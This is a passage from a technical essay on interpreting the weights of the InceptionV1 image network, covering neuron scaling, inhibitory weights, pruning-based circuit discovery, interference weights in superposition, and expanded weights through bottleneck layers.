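stays the same when either neuron is rescaled. For example, a weight of 0.5 from a neuron whose activation is usually around 100 contributes about 50, whereas a weight of 5 from one that is usually around 1 contributes about 5. Ranking the inputs to a single neuron requires only $\sigma_i$, since $\sigma_o$ is the same for all of them. The L2 norm of the raw weights includes neither, so a rescaling that changes nothing in the network's behaviour can reorder the ranking.

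*Causal Mechanism Reduction* (Asiaee, 2026) shows how much the scale of neurons can matter when choosing which ones to remove from a network. Asiaee made functionally identical copies of a network by rescaling its neurons by factors between 0.01 and 100. When a method kept the neurons with the most variable activations, the overlap between its choices in different copies (the neurons in both sets as a share of those in either) was 0.35, compared with about a third for random choices. When the score also included the squared size of the outgoing weights, the method chose the same neurons in every copy. Asiaee imposed the rescaling, so the experiment does not measure how much scales differ in an ordinary trained network.

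"Typical" can also be defined in more than one way. Because mixed3b 379 fires in 11% of cases, its mean activation over all cases is about a ninth of its mean when it is on. The first number is better for estimating its average influence, and the second for estimating its influence on images that contain a suitable curve. Pal and Rai avoid activation statistics by rescaling the network so that each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights are in a fixed balance. This makes the weights comparable between copies of the same network, but it does not account for how often a neuron is active.

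### How negative weights make a neuron more specific

If mixed3b 379 is off most of the time anyway, inhibition may seem to have little to do. But its purpose is easier to see in images that would otherwise turn a neuron on by mistake. Hamblin and colleagues use the example of a banana detector that should not respond to a duck's bill. Suppose that the detector receives input from neurons for yellow, for a long curved shape and for an eye:

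$$\mathrm{ReLU}(\text{yellow} + \text{curved} - 2\,\text{eye} - 1)$$

If each feature is either 0 or 1, a banana gives 1, while a duck's bill next to an eye gives −1 before the ReLU and 0 after it. Without the negative weight, both would give 1, and changing the bias would not help because any threshold high enough to exclude the bill would also exclude the banana. Gabriel Goh's recurring pattern of using negative weights for specialization works the same way.

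In fact, a network without negative weights could not compute most useful features at all. Wang, Powell and colleagues (2022), in *Why do networks have inhibitory/negative connections?*, prove that increasing the inputs of such a network can never lower any of its outputs, whatever its biases. This holds for any activation function that never decreases, including the ReLU, and they extend the result to convolutional networks. It rules out exclusive or (XOR), which is 1 when exactly one of two inputs is on, because turning on the second input has to lower the output from 1 to 0. One negative weight is enough to make this possible:

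$$\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B) - 2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(A+B-1)$$

This gives 1 when exactly one of the two inputs is 1, and 0 otherwise. The theorem also rules out even a simple detector for an edge that is bright on the left and dark on the right, because its response must fall when the right side gets brighter.

Negative weights are also common. Hamblin and colleagues found that slightly more than half of the weights in several networks trained on ImageNet are negative. For this reason, *Diverse visual feature selectivity is enabled through inhibitory feature surrounds* (Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez, 2024) argues that explaining a feature only by the parts that excite it, such as a rabbit by its ears, legs and eyes, is fundamentally incomplete.

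To find where inhibition makes a difference, Hamblin and colleagues sum a neuron's positive and negative attributions separately and select images where both sums are large, which they call "maximally tense images". For mixed3b 379, some contain a curve at the preferred orientation in one place and an inhibiting curve elsewhere. These correspond to the row of the table where $A$ and $B$ are both 1, in which the negative weight keeps the neuron off. Others excite and inhibit the neuron at the same position through different channels, and are harder to interpret. An image with only an inhibiting curve corresponds to the row where $A$ is 0, and shows less about why the negative weights are useful.

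The same reasoning changes how to interpret mixed3b 9. The image optimized to inhibit this neuron most contains low frequencies, but a large negative value would be of no use to later layers. Hamblin and colleagues argue that the negative weights instead keep the neuron's response moderate when low frequencies appear with something that excites it.

Some inhibition may be unrelated to the feature a neuron detects. If a layer carries more features than it has neurons (superposition), an unrelated feature can excite a later neuron by accident, and negative weights can cancel that excitation. Hamblin and colleagues showed this in small networks trained to output the absolute values of six numbers, which requires 12 hidden neurons to do exactly. Each input affected only its own output in networks with 12 hidden neurons, but in networks with fewer, inputs also excited and inhibited other outputs,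 and the inhibition kept those outputs off.

Hamblin and colleagues have indirect evidence for the same effect in InceptionV1. In the deeper layers, some images were among the 100 with the largest attributions for at least 15 of 20 sampled features, although different images activated each feature most strongly. These shared images tended to show one obvious thing, such as a dog's face, a bird or an emergency vehicle, so Hamblin and colleagues think superposition explains the overlap better than the images containing many features would. If they are right, a negative weight from a "dog" neuron to a "car" neuron could be there to remove accidental excitation, and a reader could not tell this from the labels alone.

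### Excitation and inhibition in the brain

In neuroscience, excitation makes a neuron more likely to fire and inhibition makes it less likely. Much of the inhibition in the visual cortex comes from separate cells called inhibitory interneurons. InceptionV1 has no such division, so the same curve detector can have positive weights to one later neuron and negative weights to another.

Real neurons can also have a baseline firing rate that inhibition lowers. Karantzas, Franke and colleagues (2026), in *Dual-feature selectivity enables bidirectional coding in visual cortical neurons*, recorded 453 neurons in area V1 of macaques' visual cortex and 394 in area V4. They trained models to predict the neurons' responses, then used the models to search more than a million photographs for those that would activate each neuron most and least. Many neurons fired at an appreciable rate even when the animal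 saw a plain grey screen, and particular features reduced their firing below that baseline. Inhibition alone therefore changes these neurons' output, whereas a ReLU neuron with a pre-activation of −200 already outputs zero and can't go lower. A ReLU neuron with a positive bias would be a closer match. The findings about what suppresses each neuron depend partly on the models, and Karantzas and colleagues could not entirely rule out effects of contrast.

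Some biological inhibition closely resembles the case where $A$ is 1. In cross-orientation inhibition, a V1 neuron responds less to a grating at its preferred orientation when a second grating appears at right angles to the first. This inhibition is specific to a feature, as a negative weight is. Neuroscientists also describe "blanket" inhibition, which suppresses nearby neurons regardless of what they respond to. Its closest counterpart in InceptionV1 is local response normalization.

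A nervous system can vary its behaviour without inhibitory connections. Wang and colleagues give the example of cnidarian jellyfish, whose connections are all excitatory but which can switch from slow swimming while feeding to a rapid escape by changing the properties of channels in their cells. In mammals, inhibition also helps to keep activity stable, and one hypothesis attributes epilepsy to an imbalance between excitation and inhibition. InceptionV1 does not need inhibition to keep activity stable, because its signals never return to an earlier layer.

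## Which connections matter: large weights and the long tail of small ones

The neuron mixed3b 208 detects black-and-white centres. Its diagram in *Visualizing Weights* shows the five neurons in mixed3a with the strongest weights to it and omits the other 251. Voss and colleagues generally chose the largest weights, because the smaller ones form a long tail that soon becomes impractical to inspect. They said they did not know how much of the explanation lies in that tail, but thought polysemantic neurons were a sign that it could be important.

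It is hard to tell from the weights alone which connections matter. Suppose five inputs have a weight of 1 and the other 251 have weights of 0.1 in size. The five account for 67% of the sum of squares, but if every input is active at 1 and all the weights are positive, they add 5 to the pre-activation and the rest add 25.1. If the small weights have random signs, they mostly cancel, and their total is typically about 1.6 in size. The importance of the tail therefore depends on which inputs are active together. The direct test is to prune the small weights, which means setting them to zero, and see what changes.

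### Pruning a network down to one neuron

Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez took up this question in 2022. They pointed out that a Distill diagram ignores most of a neuron's connections without measuring how much of its response survives. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, look for a small set of weights that preserves the responses of one chosen neuron. If $f(\theta;x_n)$ is the neuron's response to image $x_n$ with the original weights, and $\bar\theta$ is the pruned set, they want to keep

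$$\sum_n \bigl|f(\theta;x_n)-f(\bar\theta;x_n)\bigr|$$

as small as possible. Each weight either keeps its trained value or becomes zero. They do not retrain the network afterwards, because retraining could create a circuit that was not there before.

There are too many possible subsets to try them all, so they scored each kernel (the flat grid of weights between two neurons) and kept the highest-scoring ones. They compared four ways of scoring, along with random pruning.

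| Score | Calculation for one kernel |
|---|---|
| ActGrad | mean size of the kernel's output times the gradient of the target neuron with respect to that output |
| SNIP | mean size of each weight times the gradient of the target neuron with respect to that weight |
| FORCE | the SNIP score, recalculated over ten rounds of gradual pruning |
| Magnitude | mean size of the weights |

ActGrad estimates how much the target would change if the kernel's output became zero. For a kernel that feeds the target directly, this is the average size of its contribution to the pre-activation. For an earlier kernel, the gradient also accounts for the path from that kernel to the target. FORCE repeats the calculation because removing some kernels can make others matter more or less. Rescaling a neuron can change how kernels rank by magnitude, but it doesn't change the three gradient-based scores.

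Hamblin and colleagues tested the scores on AlexNet (an older image classifier), VGG11, ResNet18, an Inception network and a second AlexNet trained with a penalty that pushes kernels towards zero. In each network they chose 60 neurons at random from the third convolutional layer onwards. They kept between 99% and 0.1% of the kernels leading to each neuron, then correlated its original and pruned responses to 2,000 ImageNet photographs. The three gradient-based scores all did better than magnitude and performed about equally well.

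This experiment is good evidence against using magnitude to trace a circuit through a whole network. A large kernel in an early layer may reach the target only through a very weak later connection, and the kernel's size does not show that. The Distill diagrams usually rank the inputs to one neuron, where this problem does not arise, so the experiment tests them less directly.

They also used ActGrad on all 896 neurons in AlexNet's last three convolutional layers. In the version trained with a penalty, every neuron's responses still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals when about half the kernels remained. Between 37% and 46% of the kernels in those layers were already close to zero, so removing half is a smaller change than it sounds. When 20% or fewer remained, the results varied widely between neurons.

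Neuron 56 in AlexNet's third layer kept responses highly correlated with the originals after its 12,864 kernels were reduced to 13. It mainly detects a magenta dot right of centre, although its feature visualization suggested something more complicated. Few neurons can be reduced this far. When only 0.1% of the kernels remained in the penalized AlexNet, 81% of the circuits no longer had any path from the image to the target.

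The correlations may also somewhat overstate how faithful the circuits are. Hamblin and colleagues used the same 2,000 photographs to score the kernels and to test the resulting circuits. Correlation also ignores a constant shift in activation, so a pruned neuron could correlate perfectly with the original and still be active for different images.

### A test in InceptionV1

In *Automatic Discovery of Visual Circuits*, Rajaram, Chowdhury and colleagues (2024) scored connections in InceptionV1 by their attribution (activation times gradient), averaged over images of a chosen concept. Using 100 photographs of cars, they kept the five highest-scoring neurons in each of three layers. These included all four neurons in the car circuit that *Zoom In* had found from weights: the car detector in mixed4c and its three inputs with the largest weights in mixed4b. In this case, the inputs with large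 weights did matter on real images. The method also found car-detecting neurons that the original circuit omits.

Weight magnitude did less well in a second experiment. Rajaram and colleagues retrained InceptionV1 on images that each combined two ImageNet categories, such as a tabby cat and pyjamas. For each single concept, they selected neurons in the last three layers by a score they had devised, by activation, by weight magnitude or at random. They blocked the connections among the selected neurons in the first two of those layers. The effect on accuracy was negligible when they had selected neurons by weight magnitude or at random, significant when they had used activation, and much larger when they had used their own score.

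The two results are compatible. A Distill reading starts from a neuron that someone has already identified as a car detector and uses the weights to find its inputs. Weights do not show which neurons respond to tabby cats, so a large weight elsewhere in the layer may have nothing to do with tabby cats. Weight magnitude can therefore be a reasonable guide to one neuron's inputs but useless for finding the neurons that respond to a concept. *Granular Concept Circuits* (Kwon, Lee and Choi, 2025) instead ranks the connections of ResNet50 by a "neuron sensitivity" score.

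### Circuits for whole categories

Pruning can also show how much of a network is needed to recognize one category. *Dissecting sparse circuits to high-level visual categories in deep neural networks* (Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle, Vision Sciences Society, 2025) describes circuits for all 1,000 category units in AlexNet. A median of 5.0% of the connections was enough to reach 85% of the unpruned score. Removing connections often raised the score above the unpruned level. At its peak, the median score was 188.0% of the original, with a median of 13.3% of the connections left.

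Andrade and Konkle (2025) define this score, circuit substitution accuracy, in *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*. They replace one category unit's value with the value from its pruned circuit and leave the other 999 units unchanged. The score is the share of times the network names the category when it is present, minus the share of times it does so when the category is absent. Because pruning may shift the unit's overall level, they also adjust its bias to maximize the score.

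That adjustment makes the 188% harder to interpret. If a higher bias raised correct answers from 50% to 80%, and false alarms from 0.05% to 1% of the images from other categories, the score would rise from about 50 to 79 without any pruning. But with 999 other categories, the extra false alarms would outnumber the category's own images by more than nine to one. Some of the reported gain may come from the bias, unless the unpruned unit had the same adjustment. Andrade, Alvarez and Konkle suggest a different explanation: the full network needs inhibition to settle competition between interfering pathways. Their result is consistent with this explanation but does not test it.

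The amount of pruning also depends heavily on the procedure. Andrade and Konkle used a stricter threshold and tested on new images, and their circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the unpruned network. They give the circuits' average "sparsity" as 45.3%. Some researchers use this word for the share of weights removed, and Hamblin and colleagues use it for the share kept, but under either definition about half the connections remained.

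A newer version of the method prunes positive and negative connections separately to preserve the balance between excitation and inhibition. In *Excitation-inhibition balanced pruning yields sparse, accurate category computing circuits*, Andrade, Vaziri and Alvarez (2026) report AlexNet circuits that use 6% of the network and are 2% more accurate than the unpruned version. On average, a circuit kept about 93% of the weights in layer 1 but only 5.2% in layer 6, where the median connection belonged to three of the 1,000 circuits.

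Layer 6 is the first of AlexNet's three fully connected layers, which contain over 90% of its weights. InceptionV1 has only one such layer, at the end. The overall 6% therefore mostly reflects a part of AlexNet that InceptionV1 lacks. The high share kept in layer 1 suggests that early convolutional weights are much harder to discard.

A network can lose many of its small weights and keep most of its accuracy if it is retrained afterwards. In *Do Sparse Subnetworks Exhibit Cognitively Aligned Attention?* (2025), a ResNet-18 trained on ImageNette, a small set of photographs, stayed within one or two percentage points of its original accuracy after losing up to 70% of its weights, smallest first. But the researchers reset the remaining weights to their initial values and trained them again, so the original network may still have used the weights they removed.

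*Sparse but Not Simpler* (2026) contains more direct evidence that apparently unimportant weights can matter. In its experiments on vision transformers, removing 70% of the weights in one step reduced accuracy on American alligators, the worst affected category, from 92% to 48%. Restoring only the deleted weights within the alligator circuit, which contains 16.7% of the network's nodes, brought accuracy back to 92%. For every category tested, restoring its own circuit worked better than restoring an equal number of weights with similar pruning scores elsewhere. A weight's location evidently matters in ways its score does not capture.

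### Why a large weight may do nothing useful

A reader who looks only at large weights may miss important small ones, and some of the large weights may serve no purpose. Superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, can produce such weights. *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* (Olah, Turner and Conerly, 2025), an informal note from the AI company Anthropic, studies these unwanted connections.

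Their simplest model compresses a list of feature values $x$ with a matrix $W$, then tries to recover it:

$$x' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^{\mathsf T}Wx+b)$$

The product $U=W^{\mathsf T}W$ contains a "virtual weight" from every input feature to every output feature. Ideally, each feature would affect only itself. But with three features and two dimensions this is impossible, and one good compromise spaces the features evenly around a circle:

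$$U=\begin{pmatrix}1&-0.5&-0.5\\-0.5&1&-0.5\\-0.5&-0.5&1\end{pmatrix}$$

With zero bias, an input of (1, 0, 0) gives (1, −0.5, −0.5) before the ReLU and the correct output, (1, 0, 0), after it. An input of (1, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 0) after the ReLU, which is wrong because each active feature has reduced the other. Someone reading $U$ would correctly conclude that the first feature inhibits the second, and might then look for a reason for this inhibition, although the task does not require it.

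Olah and colleagues discuss two ways to define an interference weight. Under the first, interference is the difference between a virtual weight and the weight the model would have if it had enough room for every feature. Under the second, a virtual weight is interference if removing it lowers the model's loss (its error on the training task) or leaves it unchanged.

In the simple model, the useful weights are mostly larger than the interference weights, so discarding small ones would work fairly well. The note therefore adds a model with a more complicated task, in which 128 features share 16 dimensions and the two kinds of weight overlap in size. Training a simple model twice from different random starts gives another clue to which weights are useful, because those weights are large and positive both times while the interference weights differ. Olah, Turner and Conerly describe all this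 work as preliminary and deserving low confidence.

*Matryoshka attribution* (2026) learns a ranking of the virtual weights by testing many of them together. In a toy model with 128 features, keeping only the top-ranked weights gave a lower loss than keeping them all.

### Effectiveness and helpfulness in a language model

*Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, 2026) looks for interference in a trained one-layer transformer that predicts the next token, a word or piece of a word. The model has a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its parts pass information to each other through a list of 256 numbers. Writing out the virtual weights between tokens, positions, internal features and outputs turns its 2.9 million parameters into about 331 million connections.

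They measure two properties of each connection. Effectiveness is the size of its effect on the model's output probabilities, whether good or bad. For a weight $w$ that leads directly to output token $j$, they estimate it as

$$\text{effectiveness}(w)=\tfrac12\,w^2\,\mathbb E\bigl[s^2\,p_j(1-p_j)\bigr]$$

where $s$ is the activation of the source, $p_j$ is the probability of token $j$, and $\mathbb E$ is an average over the text. This formula shows how magnitude can mislead. With $s=1$, a weight of 4 to a token whose probability is one in a million has an effectiveness of 0.000008. A weight of 1 to a token with a probability of 0.2 has an effectiveness of 0.08, which is 10,000 times as much.

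Helpfulness has a sign. It is the average rise in loss when the weight is removed:

$$\text{helpfulness}(w)=\mathbb E\bigl[\text{loss without }w-\text{loss with }w\bigr]$$

The value is positive if the weight improves the predictions and negative if it harms them. A weight often helps on some tokens and hurts on others, so estimating its average effect takes a lot of text. The loss, measured in nats, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability assigned to the correct token. When the average loss rises by 0.01 nats, the geometric mean of that probability falls by about 1%.

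The token "IN" clearly shows interference. Its largest direct output weight favours "utions", which never follows "IN" in the training text, so the weight can only make predictions worse. This weight is about a thousandth as effective as the best connections from "IN". Ranking by effectiveness moves "utions" down and "E" up to second place, which makes sense because the model has to complete words such as "ACETYLCHOLINE". For a feature that responds to Chinese text, however, the largest weights are already helpful and easy to understand.

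Across the model, helpful and harmful weights occur at every magnitude. Effectiveness separates them better than magnitude does, but only at the top of the effectiveness scale, where nearly all the weights are helpful. In the middle, the two kinds are mixed.

Turner and colleagues then removed the least effective weights and measured the loss on held-out text. Removing 45% of the weights raised the loss by about 0.0001 nats, 70% by about 0.01, and 85% by about 0.07, which they round to 0.1. Removing the weights with the smallest magnitude instead raised the loss more at every level. Even so, keeping 15% of the weights leaves about 50 million connections in a one-layer model.

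The estimate of how helpfulness is distributed across connections comes closest to answering the question about the long tail. About 2.4% of the connections account for 90% of the total positive helpfulness, but reaching 99% takes 13.6%. These figures come from a random sample and assume that the effects of separate weights add up, which may not hold when many are removed at once.

### Interference in InceptionV1's bottlenecks

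In the 5x5 branch of mixed3b, all the expanded weights go through 32 bottleneck channels, so training could not set each one independently. A connection that improves one neuron may create an unwanted connection to another that shares the same channels. Some large weights in a Distill diagram could have arisen this way. This is an inference by analogy with the work of Turner, Wu and Batson, who did not study InceptionV1.

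A narrow bottleneck is likely to cause interference only if the outputs together need more independent combinations of inputs than its channels can carry. Two factors were enough to describe most of the structure in the weights of six high-low frequency detectors, and patterns this simple can pass through 32 channels with little interference. The ReLUs in the bottleneck further complicate the comparison with the language model, whose direct connections have no such step.

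*Exploring Superposition and Interference in State-of-the-Art Low-Parameter Vision Models* (2025) examines how features interfere in the bottlenecks of small image models, which makes the parallel more plausible. The paper does not measure whether individual weights help or harm the model. To measure this in InceptionV1, one could subtract a connection's contribution from the later neuron's pre-activation and record the change in classification loss over many photographs. If removing a large weight left the loss unchanged or lowered it, that weight would be a poor basis for an explanation.

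### Networks trained with few weights

*Visualizing Weights* raises the hope that sparse networks, in which most weights are zero, would remove the problem of the long tail. Researchers have since trained sparse language models. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025), the circuits for a set of simple tasks were about 16 times smaller than in ordinary models with a similar loss. Deleting the few nodes in a circuit severely damaged the model's performance on the corresponding task, so the circuits were necessary.

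Small circuits can still give the wrong explanation. Drori, in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, reproduced the main results but found evidence that the extracted circuits may not match what the model computes. Pruning an ordinary network after training also may not simplify it. In *Sparse but Not Simpler*, a vision transformer with 90% of its weights removed had circuits with slightly more nodes than those of the original.

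Sparse training also produces a different network, and its circuits need not exist in a dense one such as InceptionV1. One proposed solution is to train a sparse model alongside an existing dense model, with linear maps called bridges that convert each model's activations into the other's. The combined network has to keep working when some layers come from the sparse model and others from the dense one, which lets researchers check whether the two do the same computation.

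## Multiplying weights through the layers in between

Ranking or pruning a neuron's inputs requires a weight for each input, but the stored weights only connect neurons one convolution apart. For neurons separated by a bottleneck or by several layers, Voss and colleagues use expanded weights and interpret each one as a direct connection.

Voss and colleagues find that the compressed channels in a bottleneck are often polysemantic, which makes them hard to label. Instead of studying these channels, they therefore connect the wider layer before the bottleneck directly to the later neuron.

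### Adding up the routes

Suppose that an earlier neuron $i$ affects a later neuron $o$ through a set of intermediate neurons $m$. The first convolution has weights $V(p,i,m)$ and the second has weights $W(q,m,o)$, where $p$ and $q$ are offsets within each window. If there is no ReLU between them, substituting the first convolution into the second gives

$$z_o(x)=c_o+\sum_i\sum_d E(d,i,o)\,a_i(x+d)$$

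$$E(d,i,o)=\sum_m\;\sum_{p+q=d}V(p,i,m)\,W(q,m,o)$$

Here $E$ holds the expanded weights. Each route from $i$ to $o$ contributes the product of its two weights, and $E$ sums these products over all routes with the same total offset $d$. For example, a route that goes one step left and then one step right has a total offset of zero.

The constant $c_o$ is the later neuron's bias plus the intermediate biases, each multiplied by the weights that follow it. It does not appear in a drawing of $E$, so two neurons with identical expanded weights can still have different thresholds.

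In a one-dimensional example with a single channel at each stage, the first kernel, [1, 2, 1], blurs its input, and the second, [1, 0, −1], subtracts the blurred value on the right from the one on the left. The left value covers positions −2 to 0, and the right value covers 0 to 2.

| Position relative to the output | −2 | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Through the blurred value on the left (weight 1) | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
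| Through the blurred value on the right (weight −1) | 0 | 0 | −1 | −2 | −1 |
| Expanded weights | 1 | 2 | 0 | −2 | −1 |

The result detects an edge with more activity on the left than on the right. It covers five positions, although each kernel covers only three.

If the intermediate bias is zero, putting a ReLU between the two kernels changes nothing here, because a sum of non-negative activations with weights 1, 2 and 1 is never negative. The expanded weights are therefore exact. Swapping the kernels gives the same product, [1, 2, 0, −2, −1], but the subtraction now comes first and can produce negative values, which the ReLU sets to zero. With an input of 1 at each end and 0 elsewhere, the expanded weights predict a pre-activation of 0, but the swapped network gives 1. One therefore cannot tell from the product alone whether ignoring the ReLU is safe.

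In two dimensions, offsets add separately in each direction. Two 3x3 kernels have offsets from −1 to 1, so their sums run from −2 to 2 and the expanded grid is 5x5. The number of ways to reach each position is

$$\begin{pmatrix}1&2&3&2&1\\2&4&6&4&2\\3&6&9&6&3\\2&4&6&4&2\\1&2&3&2&1\end{pmatrix}$$

for every intermediate channel. With 64 intermediate channels, each corner weight is a sum of 64 products and the central weight is a sum of 576. A central weight close to zero can therefore come from many large contributions that cancel.

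Other researchers use the same algebra where it is exact. Guo, Alvarez and Salzmann train compact networks by replacing each linear layer with several consecutive linear layers, with no nonlinearity between them. After training, they multiply these layers back into one, and the compact network computes exactly what the expanded one did. In InceptionV1, the same multiplication is only an approximation because there are ReLUs between the layers.

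### Computing expanded weights with gradients

Writing out every route by hand becomes tedious once the path includes several branches. Voss and colleagues generally take gradients through the model instead, ignoring each nonlinear operation or replacing it with the closest linear one. The procedure has four steps:

1. Make a copy of the network in which each ReLU returns its input unchanged and a linear operation stands in for each max pooling and normalization.
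2. Choose one later neuron and one position near the middle of its grid, so that its window does not extend past the edge.
3. Calculate the gradient of the neuron's value at that position with respect to every activation in the earlier layer.
4. Cut out the part of the result where the gradient can be non-zero. Each channel of this block is the grid of expanded weights for one earlier neuron.

This works because the gradient of a linear function is its list of coefficients. In the formula for $z_o$ above, the derivative with respect to $a_i(x+d)$ is $E(d,i,o)$, and the constant disappears. The gradient is therefore the same for every image, whereas in the original network it changes whenever a ReLU switches on or off.

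With the gradient method, the reader also doesn't need to know how a particular program stores its weights, which Voss and colleagues consider a real convenience with unfamiliar models. But the result depends on which copy of the network the reader has loaded. In PyTorch's *Source code for torchvision.models.googlenet*, for example, the branch that should contain a 5x5 convolution has a 3x3 one, and a comment describes this as a known bug. Expanded weights from that branch would cover nine positions instead of 25, so they could not reproduce the curve-shaped 5x5 grids in the Distill articles.

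The simplest linear substitute for a ReLU returns its input unchanged, but this treats a neuron that is nearly always off as if it were always on. If a neuron's pre-activations follow a bell curve, the straight line that best fits its ReLU has a slope equal to the share of cases in which the neuron is on, so a neuron that is on 11% of the time would get a slope of about 0.11 instead of 1. Expanded weights calculated with a slope of 1 can therefore exaggerate routes through rarely active neurons.

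Max pooling has at least two plausible substitutes, an average and a sum. Suppose pooling covers a 3x3 window and a later neuron multiplies the result by a weight $w$. The table shows the contribution when an input neuron's activation is 1 in some of the nine positions and 0 in the others.

| Active positions | Max pooling | Average | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $w$ | $0.11w$ | $w$ |
| 3 | $w$ | $0.33w$ | $3w$ |
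| 9 | $w$ | $w$ | $9w$ |

Summing over the pooling window is right for an isolated point of activity, while averaging is right when the input is equally active everywhere. For neurons in the pooling branch of a mixed layer, the Distill diagrams repeat the single weight at every position in the window, which amounts to a sum. Averaging would divide all of such a neuron's weights by nine without changing their order. The choice matters more when tracing connections back through a whole mixed layer, because only some routes pass through its pooling branch. Averaging would divide only those routes' contributions by nine, which can alter the total.

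A natural substitute for local response normalization is its gradient when all activations are zero, where each channel's output depends only on its own input, with a slope of $k^{-\beta}$. For the second normalization, $k=2$ and $\beta=0.5$, so the slope is about 0.71. Every route from conv2d2 to mixed3a passes through this normalization, so the substitution multiplies all the expanded weights by the same number and leaves their ranking unchanged. It also removes the suppression between neighbouring channels, which no single set of linear weights can represent for every image.

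### Jumping over a bottleneck

A bottleneck is the simplest case of the general formula because its first convolution covers only one position. The sum over offsets disappears:

$$E(d,i,o)=\sum_m V(i,m)\,W(d,m,o)$$

Suppose a bottleneck has only one channel, three input neurons have weights of 3, 1 and −2 to it, and the next convolution applies the kernel [1, 2, 1]. The three rows of expanded weights are [3, 6, 3], [1, 2, 1] and [−2, −4, −2], which differ in size and sign but have the same shape. With more channels, each row is a mixture of shapes, one per channel.

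This restriction is called low rank. The expanded weights of the 5x5 branch in mixed3b can form a table with 256 rows, one for each neuron in mixed3a, and 25 × 96 = 2,400 columns, one for each position in the window of each output neuron. Because the branch has 32 bottleneck channels, this table is the product of a 256 × 32 matrix and a 32 × 2,400 matrix. Its rank, the number of independent patterns needed to build all its rows, can't exceed 32. The 3x3 branch has 128 bottleneck channels, so its limit is 128.

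The limit applies to the whole branch. A single neuron in the 5x5 branch has only 25 columns, so its part of the table would have a rank of at most 25 even without a bottleneck. But the columns for all 96 neurons must be combinations of the same 32 lists of input weights, which is why a bottleneck can cause interference.

There are also at least 256 − 32 = 224 independent ways to change the activations in mixed3a at one position without changing any of the 32 bottleneck values, so the 5x5 branch can't respond to them. This holds with or without the ReLU, because the information is lost before the ReLU.

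The ReLU does affect how the remaining information reaches the later neuron. Let $g_m(x+d)$ be 1 if bottleneck channel $m$ is on at position $x+d$, and 0 if it is off. The weights that apply to a particular image are then

$$E_g(d,i,o)=\sum_m g_m(x+d)\,V(i,m)\,W(d,m,o)$$

Setting every gate to 1 recovers the ordinary expanded weights. They describe what the branch would do if its bottleneck channels never switched off.

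For example, suppose an input neuron reaches a later neuron through two channels, and the products of the weights along the two routes are 3 and −2. The expanded weight is their sum, 1, which suggests weak excitation. But if only the first channel is off, a small increase in the input neuron's activity lowers the later neuron's pre-activation at a rate of 2, and if only the second is off, the increase raises it at a rate of 3. The sign of an expanded weight is therefore reliable for every image only when all its routes have the same sign.

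This makes a large expanded weight ambiguous. It may come from several routes with the same sign, in which case turning some gates off weakens the effect without reversing it, or it may be the difference between much larger positive and negative totals. A reader can tell these apart by summing the positive and negative products separately, which requires only the stored weights.

### Whether mixed3b is a linear function of mixed3a

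The weights of the curve detectors in mixed3b pass through a bottleneck. In *Zoom In*, Olah and colleagues acknowledge that their curve weights ignore a ReLU, but they think it is often useful to treat the two convolutions as a single low-rank matrix. The group's attribution experiments on mixed3b 379 depend on a stronger claim, that the neuron's pre-activation is a linear function of mixed3a.

The two statements can't both be exactly true of the same neuron. The neuron's branch determines which one holds, and its channel number identifies the branch because the module always joins its branches' outputs in the same order.

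| Branch of mixed3b | Neurons | Nonlinear step after mixed3a | When the pre-activation is linear in mixed3a |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1x1 | 0–127 | none | always |
| 1x1, then 3x3 | 128–319 | 128 bottleneck ReLUs at each position | while the same ReLUs are on |
| 1x1, then 5x5 | 320–415 | 32 bottleneck ReLUs at each position | while the same ReLUs are on |
| pooling, then 1x1 | 416–479 | max pooling | while the same positions hold the maxima |

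Mixed3b 379 is in the 5x5 branch, so its pre-activation is a linear function of the bottleneck's outputs but not of mixed3a's. The description in *Zoom In* is therefore the accurate one. The stronger statement, that the pre-activation is linear in mixed3a's outputs, would be true of a neuron in the first branch, such as mixed3b 9.

The contributions from mixed3a to mixed3b 379 also add up to its pre-activation, apart from a constant that comes from the biases, if we take a single image, keep all 800 gates in the neuron's window fixed, and use $E_g$ in place of $E$. The gradient on that image, calculated with the real ReLUs, is exactly $E_g$. An attribution that uses ordinary expanded weights can include contributions that never reached the neuron because a bottleneck channel was off.

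Much of the evidence that the neuron detects curves comes from running photographs and drawn curves through the complete network, so this correction would not undermine it. The correction does matter for pictures meant to show which parts of an image caused the neuron to fire. Comparing the sum of the attributions, plus the constant $c_o$, with the true pre-activation over many images would show how large the error usually is.

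### The black-and-white centre detector

Expanded weights can also connect layers that are further apart, which sometimes makes a neuron easier to understand. The five strongest inputs to mixed3b 208, the black-and-white centre detector, are mostly "black and white vs color" detectors, which respond when colour is absent. A diagram of these connections explains one black-and-white detector in terms of several others, so it doesn't show how the network recognizes that something has no colour.

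Voss and colleagues therefore expanded the weights back to conv2d2. They drew the eighteen strongest of the 192 inputs and arranged them in two rows according to a factorization of the weights. Together, these connections make mixed3b 208 respond to the absence of colour in the centre of its window.

This is because almost all the large weights into the black-and-white detectors in mixed3a are negative and come from neurons that respond to particular colours or colour contrasts. Roughly, such a detector is on unless one of these colour neurons is active. Multiplying a negative weight from a colour neuron by a positive weight from the detector to mixed3b 208 gives a negative expanded weight. If many detectors have positive weights at the centre, many kinds of colour have negative expanded weights there.

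A small example shows the arithmetic. Let $C_1$ and $C_2$ be the activations of two colour neurons at the centre, and suppose that the network computes

$$B=\mathrm{ReLU}(1-C_1-C_2),\qquad \text{output}=\mathrm{ReLU}(2B-1)$$

Ignoring the inner ReLU gives

$$\text{output}\approx\mathrm{ReLU}(1-2C_1-2C_2)$$

The expanded weights are −2 and −2, so each colour inhibits the neuron. With no colour, both versions output 1. With one colour neuron at 1, the pre-activation is −1 in both versions and the output is 0. With both at 1, the true pre-activation is still −1 and the approximation, which ignores the ReLU in between, gives −3, but the output is 0 either way.

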